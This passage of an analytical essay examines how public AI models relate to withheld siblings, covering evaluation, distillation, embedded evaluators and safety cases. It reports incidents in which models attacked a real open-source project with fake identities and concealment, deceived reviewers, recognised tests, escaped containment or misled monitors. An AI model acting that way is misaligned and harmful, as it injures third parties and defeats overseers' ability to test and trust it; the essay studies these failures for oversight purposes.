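The exact wording of such commitments can also decide whether they cover a weaker variant. In a correction to its Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models", to match the original wording. The corrected version might not cover a model that is more capable than Opus 4.5 but well behind the company's best.

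### Applying the EU conditions to Opus 5

Suppose Anthropic wanted to show that the public Opus 5 was similarly safe to Mythos 5, starting with cyberattacks. Assume that Mythos 5 qualifies as a safe reference model because Anthropic has assessed it, judged its risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. Opus 5 probably meets the condition about new routes to harm, since it is hard to think of a cyberattack that Opus 5 makes possible and Mythos 5 does not.

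Opus 5 also meets the benchmark condition. In Anthropic's July card, it scored below Mythos 5 on all five cyber benchmarks, narrowly on OSS-Fuzz (79.4% vs. 80.0%) and by a wide margin on the Firefox test. If the two models were equally good and the tests were independent, Opus 5 would come second on all five only about 3% of the time. AISI's network simulations probably wouldn't count as lightweight benchmarks, but Opus 5's results on them would matter for the condition about known differences in ability.

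The safeguards are the main difficulty. At launch, Opus 5 let every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5 blocked this at the time and passed flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so Opus 5 gave the public a much better tool for finding flaws than Fable 5 did. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that searching source code mostly helps defenders. The benchmark scores alone would not be enough for Opus 5 to qualify, but it could qualify if the AI Office accepted that the change did not foreseeably increase the risk.

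Opus 5 would probably fail the benchmark condition for biological weapons. The Code requires all of its scores to be no higher than Mythos 5's, apart from a negligible margin of error, but it scored higher on several relevant tests. Mythos 5's success in the protein-design experiment would not make up for this. Anthropic would therefore need an independent evaluator to assess Opus 5's biological risks, unless it could not find a qualified one.

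## What does the public version reveal about the withheld one?

Customers, regulators and independent researchers usually have to reason from the public version to the withheld one. How much they can learn about the withheld version depends mainly on how closely the two are related.

### Using Fable to measure Mythos

According to Anthropic's June card, Fable 5 scores broadly the same as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't trigger, so outsiders can exclude flagged attempts and treat the rest as attempts by Mythos 5.

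The flagged attempts leave a gap in the result. Suppose a tester gives Fable 500 tasks, the safeguards stop 100 of them, and the model completes 320 of the other 400. It would be tempting to credit the withheld model with 80%. But it might have failed all 100 of the blocked tasks or completed all of them:

lowest possible score = 320 ÷ 500 = 64%

highest possible score = (320 + 100) ÷ 500 = 84%

The range is as wide as the share of flagged attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it would be about 21 points, far more than the real gap between the two versions' scores.

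Repeating each task can narrow the range. If a safeguard stops two of five attempts, the other three still show how well the weights handle that task, although the model may have taken a different approach in those three. Repetition doesn't help with exploit writing, because the safeguards flag nearly every attempt, but a tester can still read the work the model did before each flag.

The same method works for behaviour such as flattery or false claims to have finished work. These tests are best run through the API without a system prompt, because the claude.ai system prompt makes the model more cautious.

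An outsider can learn less from a shared base. Judging by the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, someone who knows which attacks work on OpenAI's public GPT-5.6 Sol has a good list to try on GPT-5.6-Cyber, but can't say how often those attacks would succeed.

A smaller or older public model gives at best a lower limit on the withheld model's capabilities. Some sceptics tried to infer more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. The benchmarks are a reasonable way to compare the models' skill, but the lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about danger. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so its record doesn't show what the public would have done with an unguarded Mythos Preview.

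### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI conducted the first large test of judging a withheld language model by its smaller versions. It had trained GPT-2 in four sizes and feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released the smallest version first and used what it learned from each to decide about the next.

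| Parameters | Public release (2019) | How often readers found its news stories credible |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | no figure |
| 355 million | May | about 66% |
| 774 million | August | about 75% |
| 1.5 billion | November | about 75% |

The credibility figures come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, one of four partner organisations that studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. They generated 20 continuations of a *New York Times* article with each version and showed readers the three or four most readable. Readers rated the output of the two largest versions about as credible as the real article.

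Extrapolating from the two middle sizes would have overestimated the largest model's credibility. Credibility rose nine points between 355 million and 774 million parameters, or about eight points per doubling. At that rate, the full model would have scored roughly 83%, eight points above its actual score. The real article's credibility was probably a ceiling, since readers have little reason to trust an imitation more than the original.

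In the August edition of its report, OpenAI erred in the opposite direction by noting that the 774-million-parameter version sometimes beat the largest one. Kreps and McCain then ran a follow-up study that tested many more texts and used software instead of a person to filter them. The largest version was better overall, mostly because its best texts were better. Its lead over the 774-million version was smaller than that version's lead over the 355-million one.

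The follow-up also showed why the credibility scores had differed so little. Accuracy varied more with model size than clarity or believability did, but readers cared more about believability and often explained errors away. Asking about credibility was therefore a poor way to find out what a larger model did better.

OpenAI also tested whether software trained on a smaller model's writing could detect the withheld model's. It trained detectors on text from one size of GPT-2 and tested them on text from another, mixed with an equal number of human-written passages, so guessing would score 50%.

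| Detector trained on | Accuracy on the smallest model's text | Accuracy on the largest model's text |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest model | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| The largest model | 96.9% | 96.0% |

A platform that built its detector from the version available in February would have expected it to be wrong less than once in a hundred passages, but against the full model it would have been wrong about once in five. OpenAI offered a remedy in May by publishing samples of text from all four sizes, which let outsiders train a detector on the largest model's writing six months before they could run it.

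Evidence about misuse was harder to apply to the larger versions. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse of the smaller versions but little sign of anyone doing it, which made it more confident about releasing the larger ones. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring could easily miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. People may also have thought the smaller versions weren't good enough to build a spam operation around, in which case the lack of misuse didn't show what they would do with a better one.

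### Extrapolating across a model family

Forecasters now have many more models to work from. They commonly fit a line relating two measures across models with known results on both, then use it to estimate a new model's missing result. The missing result is often METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon on the day Anthropic announced the model, before METR had measured it. Donahue combined each model's benchmark results into one score and compared the scores with METR's time horizons for 19 models. Among the 14 most recent, a fitted line accounted for 97.7% of the variation. The line predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6.

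A LessWrong comment on the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* extrapolated from a single benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and got a horizon of 34.4 hours for the same model. Its author distrusted the figure. The benchmark probably has a ceiling below 100%, and near a ceiling a small difference in score can imply almost any difference in ability. The same method gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 6 hours, half of METR's actual figure, so a forecast from one benchmark could realistically be off by a factor of two. Donahue's broader score should do better, but a close fit to old models doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for a new one, especially one that scores higher than all of them.

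Both forecasts could also use Mythos Preview's benchmark scores, which Anthropic had published. Without those, an outsider has to extend a trend over time. Anthropic has drawn such a trend on its general capability index, using its best models from before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored above the line, and later models have stayed above it by a similar margin. In its September card, Anthropic interprets this as a one-time jump that moved the whole trend upwards. Anyone who had extended the line from the public models in March would have underestimated Mythos Preview, the first model that Anthropic withheld.

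Even a developer's measurement of its own model is imprecise. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on the index, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. It got the interval by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, so the interval covers about seven months. An outsider who has only older, related models should expect to be less certain than Anthropic.

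### Models with no public counterpart

Anthropic's August Risk Report described two internal models that the company had no plans to release. According to Mowshowitz, Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, while Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

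Model 2 is a hard case for extrapolation because its improvement over Mythos 5 was uneven. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the general index, but it scored 62.8% on CoBench, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. In CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages and has to find the cause of a real problem that the company's engineers solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that threshold.

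An outsider who had guessed Model 2's index score exactly would have expected about a month's progress and missed this. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic left out some general skills because it built the model for internal work. The order in which models appear is no more reliable a guide, since Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% on the same test, more than its successor.

Conclusions about behaviour depend even more on assumptions. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have a severe fault that showed up across many situations but had gone unnoticed. Mowshowitz agreed, "assuming Model 2 is like other Claudes in this". The public Claude models make that assumption plausible, but nobody outside the company could test it without special access. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered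 improvements.

Outsiders can sometimes judge an internal model by what it produces. In December, OpenAI published six papers by an unnamed internal model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps is equivalent to it under smooth ones. The model constructed a counterexample, known as an exotic sphere, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted the proof, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The Lean proof and the lead paper use different techniques to tell an exotic sphere from the standard one, so the result doesn't depend on a single technique.

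Anyone can check the proof in Lean, so in this one respect outsiders have better evidence about the internal model than about most public ones. The proof sets a very high lower limit on the model's mathematical ability. But a published success doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, or how much computation it needed. It also doesn't indicate whether the model would help with a cyberattack or report its own mistakes honestly, and OpenAI's public models give only weak evidence about those questions.

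### Copying a model through its answers

Some people copy a model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. When no safeguard triggers, Fable's answers come from the same weights as Mythos's, so a rival could learn from the withheld model through Fable without being a partner.

In February 2026, before Fable existed, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Stafford reports 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges in *Anthropic Just Published a Kill Chain for AI Model Theft*. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary programmers might exceed, so the provider has to find the pattern across accounts.

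This is why Fable 5 launched with a classifier to detect distillation attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The problem is worse for Fable than for most models because its main protections against cyber misuse are outside the weights. Someone who trains a model on Fable's answers doesn't get the classifiers, and can delete any refusals from the data before training.

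The cyber safeguards limit what a copy can learn directly about hacking. But Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggested that most of a model's hacking skill can come from general training in programming and long tasks, and Fable answers ordinary programming questions at full strength. Blocking answers about hacking might therefore do little to stop a copy from becoming good at it, which is a reason to detect the copying itself.

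Efforts to detect distillation attacks could get in the way of independent research. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Franco's jailbreak study made nearly 47,000 fixed attempts on Fable 5 alone. Researchers don't use the answers to train a competitor, but their traffic could look like an attack, and the provider can't see what happens to the answers afterwards.

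### Testing the withheld model directly

Some evaluators can test the withheld model directly instead of drawing inferences from the public one. Before Anthropic released the 5.1 pair, METR had access to Mythos 5.1 and its visible reasoning for ten business days. METR ran three tests of its own. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The last used a set of rated conceptual arguments to test the model's reasoning.

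Mythos 5.1 generally did better than the public models of the time. It was much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up training, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained the models on similar tasks. It was below expert level at the research report and the conceptual arguments, which needed the most judgement. METR concluded that the model would noticeably speed up researchers but probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

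METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic and background knowledge of earlier models, and used the three tests as a supplement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR also became more confident about the upper limit of the model's ability because of a source it couldn't disclose. It didn't try to verify whether the model stayed below Anthropic's own danger thresholds. The assessment is still better evidence than a forecast from Fable 5 would have been, because that forecast would probably have missed the large improvement in speeding up training.

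A short test before release doesn't help with models that a company never releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead examined several companies as a whole. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a launch is due. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

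How a company uses a model internally can matter as much as the model itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise before release, for example if a model sabotages the training of its successor. It cites a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack resulted from failures much earlier in OpenAI's development process, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

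Mowshowitz writes that in 141,006 cases, a model being evaluated had internet access that Anthropic hadn't intended. Three incidents involved hacking real websites, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests. Someone could have studied the public version for months without learning any of this.

Anthropic has since gone further than any short-term arrangement. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

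In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

METR was allowed to say that this had happened and which findings depended on redacted material. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, but readers can't examine that evidence and interpret it themselves. Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the assessment while its evidence is secret.

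OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. The team will examine training and internal use as well as evaluations, and will check whether a monitor could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what Apollo couldn't examine.

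*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The pilot focuses more on the tests than on the models. If the evaluations are sound, outsiders will have more reason to believe OpenAI's results for models they can't test, although a good test can still give a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested.

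According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of that promise. An assessor with a fixed scope can examine the models and records OpenAI has agreed to show, but may not learn of an internal model outside that scope.

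## Can a safety case written for one version be adapted to the other?

Embedded assessors can examine a withheld model more closely than outsiders can, but the developer still has to argue that the model is safe enough for a particular group of users. If the developer offers the same model to a second group, it will want to reuse as much of that argument as possible.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

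A safety case starts with a claim about a harm, for example that the lock company's public version won't help burglars. An argument connects the claim to evidence, usually through smaller claims. The company might argue that a classifier blocks questions about opening locks and that burglars can't get past it, and cite as evidence that hired testers tried for a week and failed. An argument can be wrong even when its evidence is good. Here, the testers may be right about the classifier, but a burglar could still ask the model how to disable the alarm and then break a window.

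Safety cases for AI mostly rely on three types of argument. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. A control argument is that the model could cause the harm, but safeguards will prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model wouldn't cause the harm even if it had the chance, because of how it tends to behave.

An inability argument for a stronger model can cover a weaker one if the developer has ranked them correctly. A trustworthiness argument is about the weights, so the same argument can cover both Fable and Mythos, but OpenAI would need a new one for a cyber model with extra training. Control arguments are the hardest to reuse because they depend on safeguards, which are usually the difference between the two versions.

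### One harm, two cases

Consider serious cyber misuse, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital network. A short case for letting vetted users have Mythos 5.1 with its cyber safeguards off could consist of these claims:

- The weights can produce working exploits, so access has to be controlled.
- Only vetted users can reach the model in this form.
- Those users won't attack anyone, and they keep outsiders off their accounts.
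- The model keeps to the task its user sets.
- Nobody steals the weights.

The case for offering Fable 5.1 to the public has to deal with users whom nobody has vetted:

- The weights can produce working exploits, so access has to be controlled.
- Classifiers catch requests for help with serious attacks.
- Attackers can't get past the classifiers for long enough to complete an attack.
- The fallback model and the permitted security work add little to what attackers already have.
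- The model keeps to the task its user sets.
- Nobody steals the weights.

| Claim in the case for Mythos 5.1 | Status in the case for Fable 5.1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The weights can produce working exploits | Shared | The weights are the same |
| Only vetted users have access | Fails | Anyone can sign up |
| Users are well-intentioned and keep their accounts secure | Fails | Some members of the public will be attackers, so the developer needs new evidence about classifiers and fallback |
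| The model keeps to its task | Partly shared, needs new evidence | Tests of the weights apply, but the fallback model needs its own tests |
| Nobody steals the weights | Shared | There is only one set of weights to protect |

Neither safety case can simply argue that the model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, since Mythos 5.1 built a full Firefox exploit in 98% of trials. Anthropic makes a narrower argument in its September card, distinguishing models that help people carry out known kinds of attack from models that can run whole operations alone and develop new methods. It places Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but says the model is getting closer to the higher one. If a later model reaches the higher tier, the argument will fail for both versions.

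For Fable, Anthropic also has to defend its choice of what to block. It trains the classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly benign. If a category it permits turns out to help attackers, the safety case has a gap even if the classifiers sort perfectly. The failed red-teaming attempts are evidence that the classifiers are hard to defeat, but not that they block the right things.

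Adapting Fable's case to Mythos is no easier. Mythos runs without cyber classifiers, so evidence about them doesn't apply, and the developer has to show that access is restricted. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches for human review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. The claim that only vetted users have access is therefore true of direct access to the model but not of every product built on it. Claude Security presumably limits what customers can get the model to do, but that is a control argument and needs its own evidence.

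Access can also be wider than the developer realises. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an access path to several models stayed open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it. Mythos Preview was reachable that way for about two weeks, without classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the weights. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed in the same Risk Report an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. A control argument therefore needs evidence that the safeguards are both switched on and effective.

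### Stolen weights

Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5, without the classifiers, the fallback or the vetting. In the June card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers in biology. It also concedes that a determined state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching those capabilities. The safety cases for both versions should cover this risk, because no improvement to Fable's classifiers would reduce it.

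Some invented figures show how the two cases are connected. Suppose that in a given year there is a 2% chance that someone steals the weights, a 3% chance that someone gets the full ability by defeating Fable's classifiers, and a 1% chance that someone gets it through a partner's account. If these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99) ≈ 5.9%

Perfect classifiers would reduce the risk only to about 3.0%. Writing two separate cases and adding their risks would overstate the total at 7.9%, because theft would be counted twice. A developer could also understate the risk by approving each version on its own figure (4.9% for Fable and 3.0% for Mythos) without noticing that an attacker can choose the easiest of three routes.

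Public release may make theft more likely, because serving millions of people presumably means keeping copies of the weights on more machines. Theft of the public version exposes the withheld version less when the two have different weights. For example, someone who stole OpenAI's public GPT-6 Astra would not get GPT-6 Cyber, although they could try to reproduce the extra training.

### The July 2026 incident

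Both cases also include the claim that the model keeps to its task. In July, UK AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges when some of them began acting against real people and organisations. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability, according to its *Incident Report*. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

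In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI noticed the activity only because some of the traffic went through Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from.

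Some circumstances were mitigating. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it look impossible within the rules. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told it to avoid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code change and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model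 continue from the edited summary, with another program simulating the internet.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. After the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, it found a file of instructions for Claude in the project and often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who programs with Claude would have the same file. Every clearly invalid justification they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment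 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

This is a serious problem for the withheld version's safety case. AISI is about as trustworthy as a vetted user can be, but vetting users does not stop a model from attacking third parties in the course of legitimate work. Partners who use Mythos 5 for security also have the cyber safeguards off, and some presumably give it internet access. The safety case for their use needs further claims about limits on the model's network access and monitoring while it works.

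### What the incident implies for Fable

AISI points out that its test conditions differed from those of a public release, and that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Fable's classifiers fire consistently on cyber evaluations, so they would probably have interrupted these runs, though perhaps late, as they did on ExploitBench. AISI's follow-up experiments also ran without classifiers, so they don't show how much of the attack Fable could have completed.

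A flagged request may then go to Opus 4.8, which has a similar fault. In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models, including Opus 4.8, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. Opus 4.8 has its own classifiers in normal use, and the claim that fallback makes Fable safe against this kind of behaviour depends on those classifiers, not on better judgement by the fallback model.

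The classifiers are also unlikely to fire outside cybersecurity, where Fable runs on the same weights as Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic listed shortcomings from its own everyday use of Mythos 5, including an attempt to pass off the model's code as a human's to avoid a second review. Deceiving a reviewer to finish a job is a much milder version of what happened in July, and it involved no hacking. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) cites the growing number of long tasks that models carry out without human supervision as a reason for investigating the incident. Fable's customers set many such tasks, and few of them will think to include an instruction against inventing colleagues.

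This happened in nine of 43 runs (21%), but that rate is almost useless for estimating how often it would happen with Fable. The tasks were unusually hard, and the runs were not independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The incident is much better evidence that the weights can behave this way.

### When a model recognises a test

If two versions have the same weights, any error in testing those weights affects both. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognised that it was being evaluated, and didn't always mention this in its reasoning. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will be too favourable for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Repeating the test on Fable would not expose the error, because Fable has the same weights and would recognise the test too.

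The AISI replays suggest this is a practical problem. Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that never attacked. The researchers think it may have improved on earlier Claude models partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 justified attacking real people by stating that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing bad behaviour in a simulation just because the model correctly stated that nothing was real, since models sometimes make the same claim during real use.

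Monitoring real use is a better check on such errors, and for versions with the same weights it can support both safety cases. But a monitor that relies on the model's explanation of its actions can miss the model's mistakes. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified.

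### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, it rated the risk from Mythos 5 as "very low" too, although the system card's summary said "low" until the company corrected it about two weeks later. In August, it raised the rating to "low" because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations".

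That phrase doesn't name the incidents, but there were three obvious candidates. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by Claude models that it had found in its past tests. AISI published its report on 4 August, ten days before the Risk Report came out.

The second and third disclosures are almost certainly among those Anthropic meant. Both concern Claude, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses them together. OpenAI's incident probably contributed too, since Anthropic cited it as a reason for being less sure that severe misalignment would be easy to spot. The commentary on the Risk Report describes the AISI incident as the main cause of the change. That incident may have been the most alarming, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the AISI transcripts, so it could add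 to Anthropic's uncertainty but provide little to analyse.

A fourth incident in Anthropic's own testing can't have been one of the disclosures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reported it on 9 September. The incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, and the original search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

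Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. He said nobody was monitoring the tests in any of the incidents. The lack of monitoring is a failure of control, whereas Anthropic's rating is about misalignment. But the incidents matter to the rating because the models attacked once they had the opportunity.

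Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low". It had therefore raised the rating without withdrawing any of the safety case's claims for the lower one. This is defensible, because an argument can be wrong for a reason that none of its claims covers. But readers can't tell what evidence would lower the rating again, so it is harder to check.

Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating and noticed that the case had never supported the lower one. One of its claims is that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the total couldn't have been "very low" unless Anthropic also lowered that estimate.

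### Updating the case for Mythos 5.1

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic divides misalignment into what it already knows about, severe faults that appear in many situations, and severe faults that appear only in particular ones. For each kind, it breaks down the risk as follows:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Eight claims support either low values for these quantities or the conclusion that nothing important is missing. When it released the 5.1 pair about two weeks later, Anthropic went through the claims and recorded what had changed, instead of writing a new case.

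| Claim in the August report | Update for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight | Not significantly weaker |
| Faults that Anthropic knows about are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm | Unchanged |
| An unknown severe fault that appears in many situations is very unlikely | Slightly less evidence, similar confidence |
| Unknown severe faults that appear only in some situations carry little expected harm | Slightly less evidence, similar confidence |
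| Known or situation-specific faults would probably be caught before catastrophe | No update |
| Unknown widespread faults would be somewhat likely to be caught | No update |
| Anthropic has considered enough routes to harm | No update |
| The risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low | No update |

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did somewhat better than earlier models on some tests of covert capability, but judged that stronger monitoring made up for much of the difference. The evidence about unknown faults was slightly weaker because staff had used Mythos 5.1 for less time than they had used Mythos 5 before the August report. Anthropic thought this mattered little because other arguments also supported those claims.

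This format makes it easy to see what a new version changes. It also covers Fable 5.1, at least when the classifiers don't trigger, because almost all the claims are about the weights. But the claims are less independent than they appear in the table. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail if models were good at evading oversight, because not having seen a severe fault would then be less reassuring.

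The update also depends on what Anthropic believed about Mythos 5, because Anthropic concluded that known faults posed no more risk in Mythos 5.1 than in the older model. That conclusion may be correct, but it became less reassuring in October, when AISI's experiments showed how Mythos 5 behaved even when it had information that its target was real.

An update can also replace the evidence for a claim without changing the claim. In February, Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 staff, that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found the original evidence insufficient but accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since.

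### Safety cases that change with the system

Some safety researchers propose dynamic safety cases, which a developer keeps up to date while a system is in use. Each claim is tied to a measurement with a set limit. If the measurement passes the limit, the developer has to re-examine the claim and everything that depends on it. For Fable, the developer could track how often a standard set of jailbreaks succeeds, which model handles flagged requests, and how capable the best freely available models are. If the developer replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback, it would have to re-examine the claim about fallback but not the claim about theft.

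This would suit sibling models because the developer could keep one copy of each shared claim and link it to both safety cases. After the AISI incident, the claim that the model keeps to its task would have come under review for both Fable and Mythos on the same day, even though only Mythos had been tested.

Anthropic does something similar by hand, with a Risk Report every few months and an update in each system card. Its 2025 pilot report extended its argument to a later model, Opus 4.1, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The process is slow. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the situation as of 15 July, before the release of Opus 5 and before any of the incident disclosures that changed its rating.

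More frequent updates would reduce the delay but might let risk build up unnoticed. Suppose each of five new versions raises the risk by 20%, and the developer reasonably judges each increase insignificant. Together they multiply the risk by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Comparing every version with a fixed reference point as well as with its predecessor would reveal the total increase.

A harder objection is that measurements only cover dangers someone has thought of. Mowshowitz criticizes the Risk Report on these grounds. It lists eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research and undermining government decisions, and he argues that explaining why each is unlikely provides little evidence about dangers that aren't on the list. In July, a model attacked a stranger's software project to finish an exercise, which doesn't fit any of the eight routes. The attack suggests that serious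 harm could be a by-product of ordinary work, though it was far from catastrophic, so the report wasn't wrong to leave it out.

Developers also judge their own updates, and outsiders who test one version may not test the next. AISI had tested Mythos 5's behaviour and Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic went ahead with the next pair without AISI for the first time. When AISI later included Mythos 5.1 in its replays of the July incident, that model also frequently attacked when it said that doing so would harm real people.
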